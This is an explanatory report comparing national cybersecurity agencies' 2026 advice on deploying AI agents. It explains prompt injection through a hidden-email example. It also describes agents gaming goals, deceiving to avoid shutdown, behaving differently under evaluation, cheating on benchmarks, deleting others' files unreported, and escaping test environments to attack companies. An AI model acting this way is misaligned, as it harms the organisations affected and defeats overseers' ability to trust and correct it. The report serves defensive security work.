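# Government cybersecurity advice on deploying AI agents, compared across countries

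## What AI agents are and which agencies have issued advice on them

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and takes actions through software tools, with limited or no human intervention. A chatbot can answer a question about flights, while an agent can also search the airline's site, pay with a stored card and enter the trip in a calendar. Organisations have begun to connect agents to their email, files and financial systems, and national cybersecurity agencies have begun to publish advice on how to do it safely.

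Agencies of at least nine governments have issued or co-signed cybersecurity advice on deploying AI agents: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, New Zealand, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They mostly agree on basic security habits, and almost all recommend limiting what an agent can reach. They differ more on how much work to give an agent and how far a written rule can restrain it. Some of the differences are smaller than they look, because the agencies wrote for different readers. Taiwan's advice suits a person installing an assistant on a spare computer, while the American guidance of October 2026 is mainly for companies that train and test the most capable models.

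### The parts of an agent

Suppose an office manager types a request to an AI agent to move Thursday's meeting with the caterer to next week and let the other guests know. The agent is built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge quantities of text to produce more of it. The model can only output text, so it cannot open a calendar itself. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action.

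The harness first sends the model the manager's request and a list of tools for reading the calendar, changing an event and sending email. The model outputs a line in a set format that names the tool for reading the calendar. The harness recognises the format, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. Tuesday at ten is free, so the model outputs a second tool request to move the event, and then a third to send the emails. The loop continues until the model produces a closing message or the harness stops it.

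An agent's memory and permissions also matter for security. Memory is text that the harness stores and feeds back in later sessions, such as a note that the caterer prefers mornings. Permissions are whatever the agent's accounts and keys allow it to do. If the manager gave the agent a full email login, the agent can also read salary letters and empty the inbox, neither of which it needs to do to move a meeting.

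The agencies describe the parts of an AI agent in much the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with five partner agencies. This report calls it the Five Eyes guidance, after the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The six agencies list an agent's parts as the LLM, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. They say an agent differs from an ordinary LLM system in that it pursues loosely specified goals, acts on its own and makes long-term plans. Some agents can also start other agents, called sub-agents, to handle parts of a task.

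An agent's abilities depend on its harness as well as its model, so an organisation cannot judge what an agent can do from the model alone. In separate advice on using AI for cyber defence, ASD argues that a capable harness running mid-tier models can achieve results comparable to those of the best models. One of its examples is Microsoft's MDASH, which coordinates more than 100 specialised agents to find software flaws and prove that an attacker could exploit them. In September 2026 ASD published guidance specifically on how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk.

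Agencies use different terms for agents, and they also differ on whether the model is part of the agent. The US October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), covers "SI agents", because the US government now prefers "Super Intelligence" as its term for AI. An SI agent consists of at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software", another name for the harness. *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), instead treats an agent as the component that receives a model's output and translates it into operations, so the model is not part of the agent. The Irish agency therefore lists models and agents as separate assets at risk, and warns that a poorly integrated model exposes the agent to misuse. *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with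 Zero Trust* (2026), from the French and German agencies ANSSI and BSI, has a broader scope and covers systems built on LLMs, whether or not they can act.

### Prompt injection

Now suppose the caterer's next email contains a line in white text on a white background, which the manager does not see, instructing any AI assistant to forward the last twenty invoices to an outside address. The harness puts the email into the same text as the manager's request, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the manager's instructions from the email's contents. If the model follows the hidden instruction, it outputs a request to send the invoices, and the harness sends them from the manager's account. This is called prompt injection, in which an AI model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, as if its user had given them.

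An attacker may be able to direct an agent by planting instructions in material it reads, without breaking into a computer or stealing a password. The *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (March 2026)* (2026) from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs warns that malicious instructions in a web page or community message may be enough to get OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that can operate a whole computer, to open a backdoor or delete files. ASD and its partners describe a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Web search results can also carry instructions, as can tool output, which the harness feeds back to the model.

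In May the Five Eyes agencies recommended filters that look for malicious instructions, but described input controls as a partial remedy. ASD has since gone further, as iTnews reported in *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*. If prompt injection cannot be fixed, organisations have to plan for a hidden instruction getting through and work out what the agent could reach when that happens.

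Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. ASD and its partners describe an agent whose goal is to keep a system running as much as possible, and which might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. NIST, NSA and CISA focus their October practices on this kind of failure. They define a "control incident" as significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker directed, and they exclude actions that result from prompt injection. Advice on "agent incidents" may therefore cover different events depending on which agency wrote it.

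### Least privilege, zero trust and where a safeguard sits

Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. The rule is much older than AI agents, but agents make it easy to break because broad access makes them convenient. ASD and its partners mention a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. For the caterer's meeting, the agent needs to change events in one calendar and send mail from one account, and both permissions could expire at the end of the day. With those limits, the hidden line about invoices may still mislead the model, but the agent can't access the invoices.

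In security, an agent's "blast radius" is everything that could be damaged if the agent fails or is taken over. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) includes the agent's credentials in its blast radius. These credentials include API keys, which are strings of characters that let one program log in to another, and sessions that are already logged in.

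Least privilege limits how much access an agent gets, and zero trust adds a check each time the agent uses that access. This security design treats no user, device or component as trusted by default. Many older networks checked users only when they entered, then let them move around freely. The Five Eyes agencies describe how an agent can inherit this weakness when a system checks its permissions only once, at start-up. An attacker who later gains control of one component can then use the old approval for actions that nobody would have approved. Under zero trust, the mail system would check again when the agent tried to send twenty invoices to an unknown address. ANSSI and BSI based their whole paper on zero trust, and they recommend limited access rights, transparent decision-making and human supervision of critical decisions.

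Safeguards also differ in whether they depend on the model's behavior. The office manager could write into the agent's standing instructions that it must never email outsiders, or the IT department could set the mail server to reject any message from the agent's account to an outside address. The instruction is a model-level safeguard, which protects only as far as the model behaves well. Training and built-in refusals are also model-level safeguards. The mail server's block is an environment-level safeguard, which is enforced outside the model and holds whatever the model does. Other examples are permissions, network blocks and sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments that limit what a program can reach. A harness usually contains both kinds of safeguard, because it includes the text of the instructions and ordinary code that refuses certain tool requests.

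The agencies recommend both kinds, with different emphasis. The balance matters for long-running agents because a model can process only so much text at once. A harness may compress older material to make room, and a safety rule can be lost in the process. Taiwan's Administration for Cyber Security (ACS), part of the Ministry of Digital Affairs, advises users to write important rules into a memory file that the agent loads on every run. That makes a rule harder to lose, but the model must still obey it. Turner reports that the NCSC also suggests repeating critical instructions but warns, "do not rely on prompting alone".

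Environment-level safeguards can also fail, because the people who build them make mistakes. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to assume, when designing controls, that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. A network block is therefore sure to stop an agent, whatever the model outputs, only if the block has no such flaws.

### What kind of advice this is

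A national cybersecurity agency watches for attacks on a country's networks, helps organisations respond to them, issues warnings and gives advice on prevention. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, for example, recorded 73,093 items of threat intelligence from government bodies and 55 reported incidents in its report for March 2026. Some agencies are intelligence services or part of one. ASD and the US National Security Agency (NSA) collect foreign signals intelligence, the UK's NCSC is part of GCHQ, and Canada's cyber centre belongs to the Communications Security Establishment. Others are civilian bodies, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and France's ANSSI. Both kinds see attacks on many more victims than a single company does, since a company mostly sees attacks on itself.

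This report compares advisories. An advisory is advice published by a government agency, and it does not by itself create a legal duty. Advisories are easily confused with other material that the same agencies issue or cite.

A vulnerability alert concerns a particular flaw in a particular product. The Taiwanese report uses the term for verified flaws that attackers have not yet widely exploited, and puts flaws with known successful attacks in a separate category. One of its alerts covers eight flaws in Veeam's backup software, the worst rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity, and says a patch is available. Installing the patch completes an administrator's response to that alert, whereas following advice on agents takes continuing work, particularly if prompt injection has no fix.

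Agencies also issue alerts about general threats. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) warns that attackers are using agents to automate parts of their intrusions, and urges organisations to patch their systems, strengthen logins and expose fewer systems to the internet. It covers agents used against an organisation, so it offers little advice on running one's own. ASD's alert *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations* is more relevant. It covers misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing aims that their developers or users did not intend.

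A standard sets out requirements, usually negotiated in a standards body, in a form that a buyer can write into a contract or an auditor can check. In May the NCSC pointed readers to ETSI EN 304 223, a standard containing baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI systems, including agents. Laws, unlike standards, impose duties. NCSC-IE separates law from advice by first listing the laws that bind Irish public bodies, including the EU's AI Act and data protection regulation, and then offering its own assessment as a baseline to work from. CISA can also issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies, and its November alert refers to one such directive as a guide to which patches to install first.

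### The documents compared

Six agencies wrote the Five Eyes guidance: ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre, CISA, the NSA, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May 2026, and NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) has the same date. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued its own web version, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), on 21 July and last modified it on 10 September.

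The agencies first go through what can go wrong, under the headings of privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. They then arrange their recommendations by the stages of an agent's life:

- **Design** covers an agent's identity, the points at which people can step in, and layers of defence, so that one failure does not bring down the system. The agencies wrote it mainly for developers.
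- **Develop** is for developers and vendors. It deals with training, evaluation and third-party components, and with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.
- **Deploy** is for vendors and for operators, the organisations that run an agent. The advice is to work out likely attacks beforehand, widen the agent's access in phases and isolate it where possible.
- **Operate** has the same readers and turns to the agent in daily use, starting with continuous monitoring and auditing.

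A company that buys a finished agent and switches it on is an operator, so the last two parts are meant for it. Some of the earlier advice is also relevant. For example, the development part recommends restricting an agent to an approved list of tools, and the buyer may well have to decide what goes on the list. A buyer cannot control other items in that part, such as training the agent in simulated environments so that it learns the consequences of its actions. The agencies suggest that operators use the first two parts when choosing a product, which seems sensible.

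NCSC's *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026) followed on 15 May as a short summary of the joint guidance for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or operates agents. It mainly advises starting small and keeping to low-risk tasks. Turner describes the agency's next post, on 20 August, as aimed primarily at organisations building environments in which agents will work with significant autonomy. This change of audience does not necessarily mean the NCSC had become less cautious. AI models had taken unsanctioned actions in several incidents between the two posts, and organisations already giving agents more freedom needed more specific advice than to begin with small pilots.

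The NCSC labelled the August post interim. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that formal guidance is in development and will eventually replace the post. The agency does not appear to have published that guidance as of early December 2026.

The American practices issued in October were a response to the same series of incidents. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that over the summer OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from testing environments and hacked real organisations. CISA, the NSA and CAISSI, a Commerce Department centre, wrote ten voluntary practices, arranged by the stages of an incident (prepare, detect, respond, recover, report). The Five Eyes agencies had instead arranged their advice by the stages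 of building and running an agent. The American practices are primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision, though the agencies say they "may also apply" to those who deploy such agents. An ordinary business can use some of them but will probably find others excessive. For example, few businesses need to worry about an agent copying its own model files. Australia's ASD has also published advice on the subject, *Securing AI testing environments*.

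| Document | Issuer | Date | Type and length | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS advice | Administration for Cyber Security, under Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs | March 2026 | Five suggestions within a monthly report | Anyone who installs an agent such as OpenClaw |
| Five Eyes guidance | ASD, CISA, NSA and the cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK | 1 May 2026 | Joint guidance, about 28 pages | Government, critical infrastructure and industry |
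| BSI–ANSSI paper | ANSSI and BSI | 12 May 2026 on ANSSI's page; August 2025 in press reports | Paper on design principles | IT professionals |
| First NCSC post | UK NCSC | 15 May 2026 | Blog post, about 900 words | Anyone who designs, develops, deploys or operates agents |
| NCSC interim advice | UK NCSC | 20 August 2026 | Blog post, pending formal guidance | Organisations building environments for highly autonomous agents |
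| Australian harness guidance | ASD | September 2026 | Guidance | Organisations assessing the risks of a harness |
| US October guidance | NIST, NSA and CISA | October 2026 | Ten voluntary practices, version 1.0 | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents; possibly deployers |
| Irish risk assessment | NCSC-IE | 2026 | Risk assessment, about 40 pages | Technology and security chiefs and senior managers in public bodies |

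ANSSI's page gives the date of the BSI–ANSSI paper as 12 May 2026, but press reports place its first release in August 2025. If the earlier date is right, the French and German agencies wrote it before any other agency in the table had issued advice, and long before the incidents of summer 2026. It would then be unfair to assume that they left out a later concern because they thought it didn't matter.

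Ireland's assessment is unusual because it rests partly on a survey and interviews. NCSC-IE found that AI adoption in the Irish public sector was at an early but accelerating stage, that a significant number of respondents were considering agents in the near term, and that few organisations had monitoring specific to AI. The agency says it is "fully supportive" of adopting AI in general across the public sector, a more positive opening than that of the Five Eyes agencies' advice on agents. However, it singles out agents as an emerging risk because they often hold elevated credentials and can act at scale.

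The table has no rows for China, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, India, the Netherlands or ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. They may still have issued advice on AI agents. NCSC-IE refers Irish public bodies to ENISA's frameworks for securing AI, which cover AI systems in general rather than agents specifically.

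## What the agencies assume can go wrong

Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's firewall logs, which record the traffic the firewall let through or blocked. An outsider may have manipulated the agent by hiding an instruction in a web page. The company may have misconfigured it by letting it delete files it only needed to read. Or the agent may have misbehaved with no attacker present, because its task was to free disk space and the logs took up a lot of it.

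The company loses its logs in each case, but the remedies differ. A filter for hidden instructions would not have stopped an agent that was clearing disk space. Removing the agent's permission to delete logs would have prevented the loss in every case, which helps explain why agencies with quite different concerns all recommend least privilege.

The agencies plan for manipulation and misconfiguration, which were familiar problems long before AI agents. They differ more in how much they say about misbehaviour. It is the main subject of the US October guidance, and the Five Eyes agencies discuss it in some detail, while Taiwan's ACS mentions only one mild form.

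### The five risk categories of the Five Eyes guidance

ASD and its partners sort the risks of agents into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. They give a short scenario for each.

Privilege comes first because an agent's permissions limit the harm it can do. An agent can get too many permissions through a careless grant, a misconfiguration or an accidentally inherited role. The problem grows when agents trust each other. If agent A acts on anything agent B sends, an attacker who takes over B can use A's permissions as well.

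An attacker can sometimes misuse an agent without taking it over. In a "confused deputy" attack, a user with few permissions gets a program with many to do something the user could not do directly. For example, an intern who can't open the payroll file might ask the HR department's agent to summarise it. The agencies also warn that attackers can impersonate an agent by stealing the secret key it uses to log in. Keys are easier to steal if they never change or if several agents share them. Software that looks for unusual behaviour may miss the impersonation because the activity appears to come from a trusted agent.

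Design and configuration risks come from choices that people make before the agent starts work. In the agencies' scenario, an organisation sets up an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up accounts. It adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing what that component can access, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over the component and uses the old approvals to reach account management functions. This agent is poorly separated from the ones that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker moves on to those and manipulates payments. The organisation could have limited the damage by reviewing the component's access properly, checking permissions again after start-up, or separating the agents better.

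In the behaviour scenario, an agent installs security patches on company devices and has permission to write almost anywhere in their file systems. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, which its permissions allow even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group.

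This scenario is an odd example of a behaviour risk, since the agent followed its instructions. It would fit just as well under privilege, because a person manipulated the agent and the organisation had given it too much access. Part of the risk is still specific to agents, because an ordinary patching script with the same permissions can't be given new tasks in plain language and would have left the logs alone. An agent may accept such tasks from anyone who can reach it, unless something outside the model checks who is asking.

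The structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. In the agencies' scenario, several agents divide the work of planning, finding information and carrying out tasks, and the trouble builds up in steps:

1. A small flaw in the coordinating software makes the agents replan repeatedly and hand each other vague subtasks.
2. The extra messages and tool calls strain the system until parts of it fail.
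3. Some agents then produce made-up results, and agents further down the chain accept them as true.
4. One agent picks a malicious or misconfigured tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system.
5. Those instructions take over another agent. The others trust it, so it can spread false information and get at sensitive data.

The first three steps don't require an attacker. Inspecting each agent separately might not reveal the problem, because much of it lies in how the agents respond to each other. The six agencies therefore recommend safety engineering methods that look for hazards in the interactions between parts, such as System Theoretic Process Analysis, and refer readers to MIT's materials on that method.

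Experiments support the general worry that agents pick up each other's faults. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The experiments studied cheating, where an agent passes an automated check without properly doing the task, so they do not directly measure how honest errors spread. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The effect carried over to a fresh problem with no teammates' work to copy, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record.

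In the agencies' scenario, errors spread because nobody checks them. Vaid's results suggest that checking may not be enough, since 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. An organisation that runs a chain of agents may need to remove rejected work from the agents' shared record as well as mark it.

Accountability risks make a failure hard to explain afterwards. In the agencies' scenario, several agents together mistakenly approve a payment. Each handled only part of the decision, and the logs are fragmented. Running the task again may not reproduce the error, since an agent can act differently on the same prompt. Agents can also start sub-agents that the operator does not see, and tools may act outside monitored areas. The organisation may therefore be unable to tell whether the cause was manipulation, misconfiguration or misbehaviour, and may fix the wrong thing.

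Three of the five scenarios include a malicious person from the start. The scenario with a chain of agents begins with a software flaw, and the mistaken payment can happen without an attacker.

### Specification gaming, deception and behaviour under evaluation

In the Five Eyes agencies' clearest example of misbehaviour, an agent turns off security updates because its goal is to keep a system running. They call this specification gaming, which means achieving a goal as written in a way that defeats its purpose. Researchers usually call it reward hacking when the goal is a score or a reward.

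One cause is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many ways of doing a task, and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. NIST explains that unless developers design these tasks carefully, models may settle on unintended solutions that also earn a high reward. A customer can create a similar problem by giving incomplete instructions. For example, an instruction to minimise downtime omits that the business also wants its updates, which most human administrators would take for granted.

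The UK's NCSC made the same point more briefly in its May post, which New Business reprinted. It warned of unpredictable behaviour when "goals can be interpreted in ways that a human would not expect". This is milder than talk of gaming, but it also implies that an agent can follow the literal wording of a request and still do damage.

ASD and its partners go further, writing that some AI systems have shown a capacity for "strategic deception", which includes giving false information and hiding capabilities or intentions. An agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, or find a vulnerability and conceal it. The agencies are fairly careful about attributing intent, and introduce the topic as actions that "humans would interpret as sycophantic or deceptive". Whether or not an agent intends to deceive, its report of its own work may be false, so a security team needs another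 way to find out what happened.

The agencies also warn that agents may change their behaviour under evaluation. Designers optimise agents to do well on important tests, and the agents may adapt to whatever situation they appear to be in. Security testing generally assumes that a product will behave the same way in use as it did in the test. If a patching agent leaves the firewall logs alone when it appears to be in a test, a clean result is weak evidence of what it will do on the buyer's real devices.

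The agencies suggest varying the conditions of an evaluation, such as its timing and whether other agents are present, and looking for differences between what an agent says it intends and what it does. Both seem useful, but the agencies say that current evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real use, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". They conclude that organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

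### How other agencies weigh the threats

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs focuses mostly on outsiders and careless users. ACS warns about hostile web pages and messages, and about "skill packages", downloadable add-ons that may contain malicious instructions or links to malware. This concern fits the ministry's own records, in which six of the 55 incidents reported that month (about 11%) came from using or downloading software from unknown sources, although the ministry does not connect those incidents to agents.

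ACS also expects users to make mistakes. It tells them not to install an agent on the computer they use for daily work or give it their personal passwords, and it recommends temporary credentials partly because people forget to cancel old ones. Its only example of misbehaviour is an agent that forgets its safety rules, which ACS treats as a storage problem. The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents may bypass their instructions to reach a goal, but ACS does not discuss agents that get around rules they still have access to.

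Germany's BSI has separate guidance on evasion attacks, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker crafts an input to make a model depart from its intended behaviour without altering the model itself. These attacks require an attacker, so advice on them doesn't cover an agent that goes wrong by itself. The zero-trust design in the BSI–ANSSI paper is broader in effect, because a system that checks each request can refuse a forbidden one whether the agent was manipulated or is misbehaving by itself. But such a check normally establishes only whether the agent has permission, so it wouldn't stop an agent that is allowed to turn off updates from doing so.

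By contrast, the US October guidance excludes anything that an attacker directed from its "control incidents". If agents exploit misconfigurations as often as the American agencies expect, mistakes such as wrongly set permissions also become more serious. A wrongly set permission used to be fairly harmless until an attacker noticed it, but now the organisation's own agent may notice it first.

| Document | Manipulation by an outsider | Misconfiguration | Misbehaviour without an attacker |
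|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | Major concern, in all five categories | Major concern, with a category of its own | Discussed in detail, including deception |
| First NCSC post | Brief mention of jailbreaking and prompt injection | Warning about agents with too much access | Goals read in unexpected ways |
| ACS advice | Hostile pages, messages and skill packages | Agents on work computers or with personal passwords | Forgotten safety rules only |
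| BSI–ANSSI paper | Zero trust limits what a manipulated component can do | Limited access rights | Same checks apply, whatever the cause |
| BSI on evasion attacks | Whole subject | Not the subject | Not the subject |
| US October guidance | Excluded from "control incidents" | Agents expected to find and exploit flaws | Main subject |

The summer's escapes from testing environments probably explain some of the American emphasis, but they can't explain all of the difference, because the Five Eyes agencies were already writing about deception in May.

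### How often agents misbehave

Current tests suggest that some models misbehave quite often and others rarely. An agency might reasonably leave misbehaviour out of its advice if it hardly ever happened with any model.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The benchmark covers 20 models, and each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 software environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

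Cheating here includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that software teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This resembles the case of the firewall logs and the disk space.

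| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so the choice of model makes a large difference. Small gaps in the table mean much less. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which includes the rates of several models near it in the table. Real tasks may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios do, so 0.8% is not the chance that an agent will cheat on a given task at work.

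A low score may also be less trustworthy than a high one. If agents can adapt to evaluations, as the Five Eyes agencies warn, some may cheat less in a test than they would elsewhere. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in developers' training data. This helps prevent agents from memorising answers, but it may not stop them from recognising that they are being tested. The company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

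Agents' cheating is hard to measure because researchers usually rely on people or other AI models to spot it, and both can be unreliable, as Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses them.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, also bear on the agencies' warnings about deception. The institute gave five frontier models a set of cyber tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, so asking an agent whether it followed the rules is a poor way to check.

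Misbehaviour also occurs outside laboratories, although the evidence there is weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts. Nobody has verified them, and an AI model sorted them into types, sometimes several per incident. The most common type, at 43%, is overeagerness, in which an agent does more than it was asked. Destructive actions account for 17%, and reward hacking, in which an agent games a score, for 6%. About 79% of the incidents were rated negligible or minor, and 121 (3.4%) were rated severe. The collection cannot show how common misbehaviour is, because it does not count the times agents worked properly. It does suggest that organisations are more likely to encounter overeagerness than reward hacking.

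A model that rarely cheats may still be easy to manipulate. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to prompt injection in Gray Swan's tests, but cheated more than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A buyer who checks only for cheating, or only for resistance to prompt injection, learns little about the other threat.

### Agents that attackers use

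The risks described so far come from agents that an organisation chooses to run. Agencies publish separate advice about agents run by attackers. In its alert of 30 November 2026, CISA calls the attackers' software "agentic offensive frameworks" and names ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. The agency says it has responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. A CISA spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

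CISA argues that AI hacking frameworks let attackers work faster, pursue more organisations and try more routes into each, but don't change the techniques attackers use or the flaws they look for. Otto (2026) reports in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* that the UK and Canadian cyber centres and agencies in Switzerland, Italy and Germany have published similar warnings. Taiwan's government faced attacks involving AI agents in July 2026, four months after ACS published its five safeguards, which deal only with agents that people install themselves.

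An organisation needs both kinds of advice, but the agencies do little to connect them. CISA helped write the Five Eyes guidance, but the alert's list of further resources omits it. The list contains warnings from the FBI, Canada and the UK about attackers' tools, two company blogs, and advice for service providers on communicating. ASD and its partners refer readers to material on how frontier models affect cybersecurity, but the attackers in their five scenarios do not use agents of their own.

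The overlap is still large. If attackers can try more routes into more organisations, they are more likely to find an agent with a badly protected key or too much access. CISA tells organisations to rehearse for stolen identities, exposed credentials and abuse of the permissions that programs use to call each other. The Five Eyes agencies describe attackers taking over agents in these same ways. CISA also recommends limiting the access of "service principals", the identities under which software logs in. An organisation's agent will often have one.

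Agents make attacks harder to detect. CISA advises watching for sudden bursts of activity and unusual outgoing traffic, but a busy, harmless agent could also produce either. A security team that does not know which agents its colleagues are running may waste time on false alarms, or get so used to them that it misses a real attack.

Roy Katmor of Orchid Security comes closer to joining the two subjects. Quoted in Zurier (2026), *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, he welcomes the emphasis on securing machine identities and says defenders still govern access at human speed while attackers work at machine speed. His argument applies as much to an organisation's own agents as to its other software, since each has an identity that an attacker could use.

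An agent can also be of both kinds, deployed by one company and an intruder at another. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The US October guidance is relevant to OpenAI's side of such an incident, and CISA's alert has advice that would help a company in Hugging Face's position.

### Whether the risks are new

The agencies also describe the novelty of these risks differently. ASD and its partners want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, "rather than treating it as a separate or standalone discipline". They reason that AI systems are IT systems, which run on ordinary hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other software. CISA repeated the recommendation when it announced the guidance, and the NCSC's May post says that many of the risks "are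 not new". The US October guidance, however, refers to "novel considerations".

The two documents are mostly consistent, as one would expect, since CISA and the NSA helped write both. The Five Eyes agencies mostly address who should handle agents and which framework should cover them. An organisation can put its existing security team in charge and still need to teach that team new things. In the same guidance, the agencies say that rules designed for people do not always work for agents, that security tools for agents have gaps, and that existing lists of threats may miss attacks unique to agents.

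Least privilege, separate networks and protected logs work much as they did before AI agents. An organisation can also use them without first deciding which threat worries it most. For a small company that lets an agent manage its calendar, using these controls well probably deals with most of the danger.

Existing practice fits agents less well where it depends on an assumption that agents break. Testing before release relies on a product behaving the same way afterwards. Patching depends on finding a flaw to fix, but the code may have no flaw when an agent takes a badly worded goal too literally. Incident response often begins with a search for an intruder, but a misbehaving agent has a valid account and a legitimate task. The nearest familiar case is an employee who misuses access, and ASD and its partners compare a compromised agent to an insider threat. However, the threat of discipline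 or dismissal, which an employer can use against an employee, does little to deter an agent.

The language differs partly because the documents are written for different readers. A laboratory that trains highly capable agents is more likely than an office that buys one to sort its email to see behaviour nobody has seen before. But businesses can buy many of the models in Gray Swan's tests, so misbehaviour is a problem for them too. The NCSC's May post emphasises familiar risks, but it advises organisations to extend their incident plans to cover agents' failures and loss of control as well as misuse.

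## Which tasks agencies say agents may be given

The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to give agents only low-risk work. The UK's NCSC helped write that rule, but its August advice instead asked for stronger safeguards as an agent gets more freedom. Authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong restricted a single product, OpenClaw, in parts of the public sector.

### The ceiling on risky and sensitive tasks

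ASD and its partners say in the introduction that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A task has to meet both conditions. The rule seems to exclude restarting a public website, which involves no secret data but can take a service offline. It also seems to exclude summarising staff medical records, which may do little harm if a person checks the summary but involves sensitive data.

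The agencies don't define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive". The closest they come is a later recommendation to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. This helps organisations judge which tasks are low-risk, since an office can easily undo a renamed file but usually not a payment. Organisations have to use their own data classification rules to decide what is non-sensitive, because the recommendation is less help there.

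Restricting the tasks agents may be given limits the damage even when other safeguards fail. It also fits the agencies' pessimism about testing, since it makes sense to limit what is at stake if nobody can reliably validate an agent.

The rest of the document is hard to reconcile with the rule. The agencies begin by saying that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and "support mission-critical capabilities". They call security controls crucial but don't tell the operators of those agents to stop. They then recommend controls for work that the rule plainly excludes. They want several agents to agree before an action with moderate stakes, and a person to approve a high-stakes action as well. They also advise organisations to put "high-risk agents" in separate domains, though an organisation that followed the rule would presumably have no such agents.

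The advice on access is also puzzling. The agencies say never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems". This seems to allow limited access to sensitive data, which an agent doing only non-sensitive tasks would not need.

The tension is partly resolved if the extra controls are meant for risky steps within low-risk tasks. For example, an agent tidying a shared folder may find a critical record, and a person should decide whether to delete it. But that doesn't explain the references to high-risk agents. Perhaps the agencies also wanted to help organisations that already use agents for riskier tasks. That would be reasonable, but the agencies don't give this as a reason.

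### Whether the ceiling can rise

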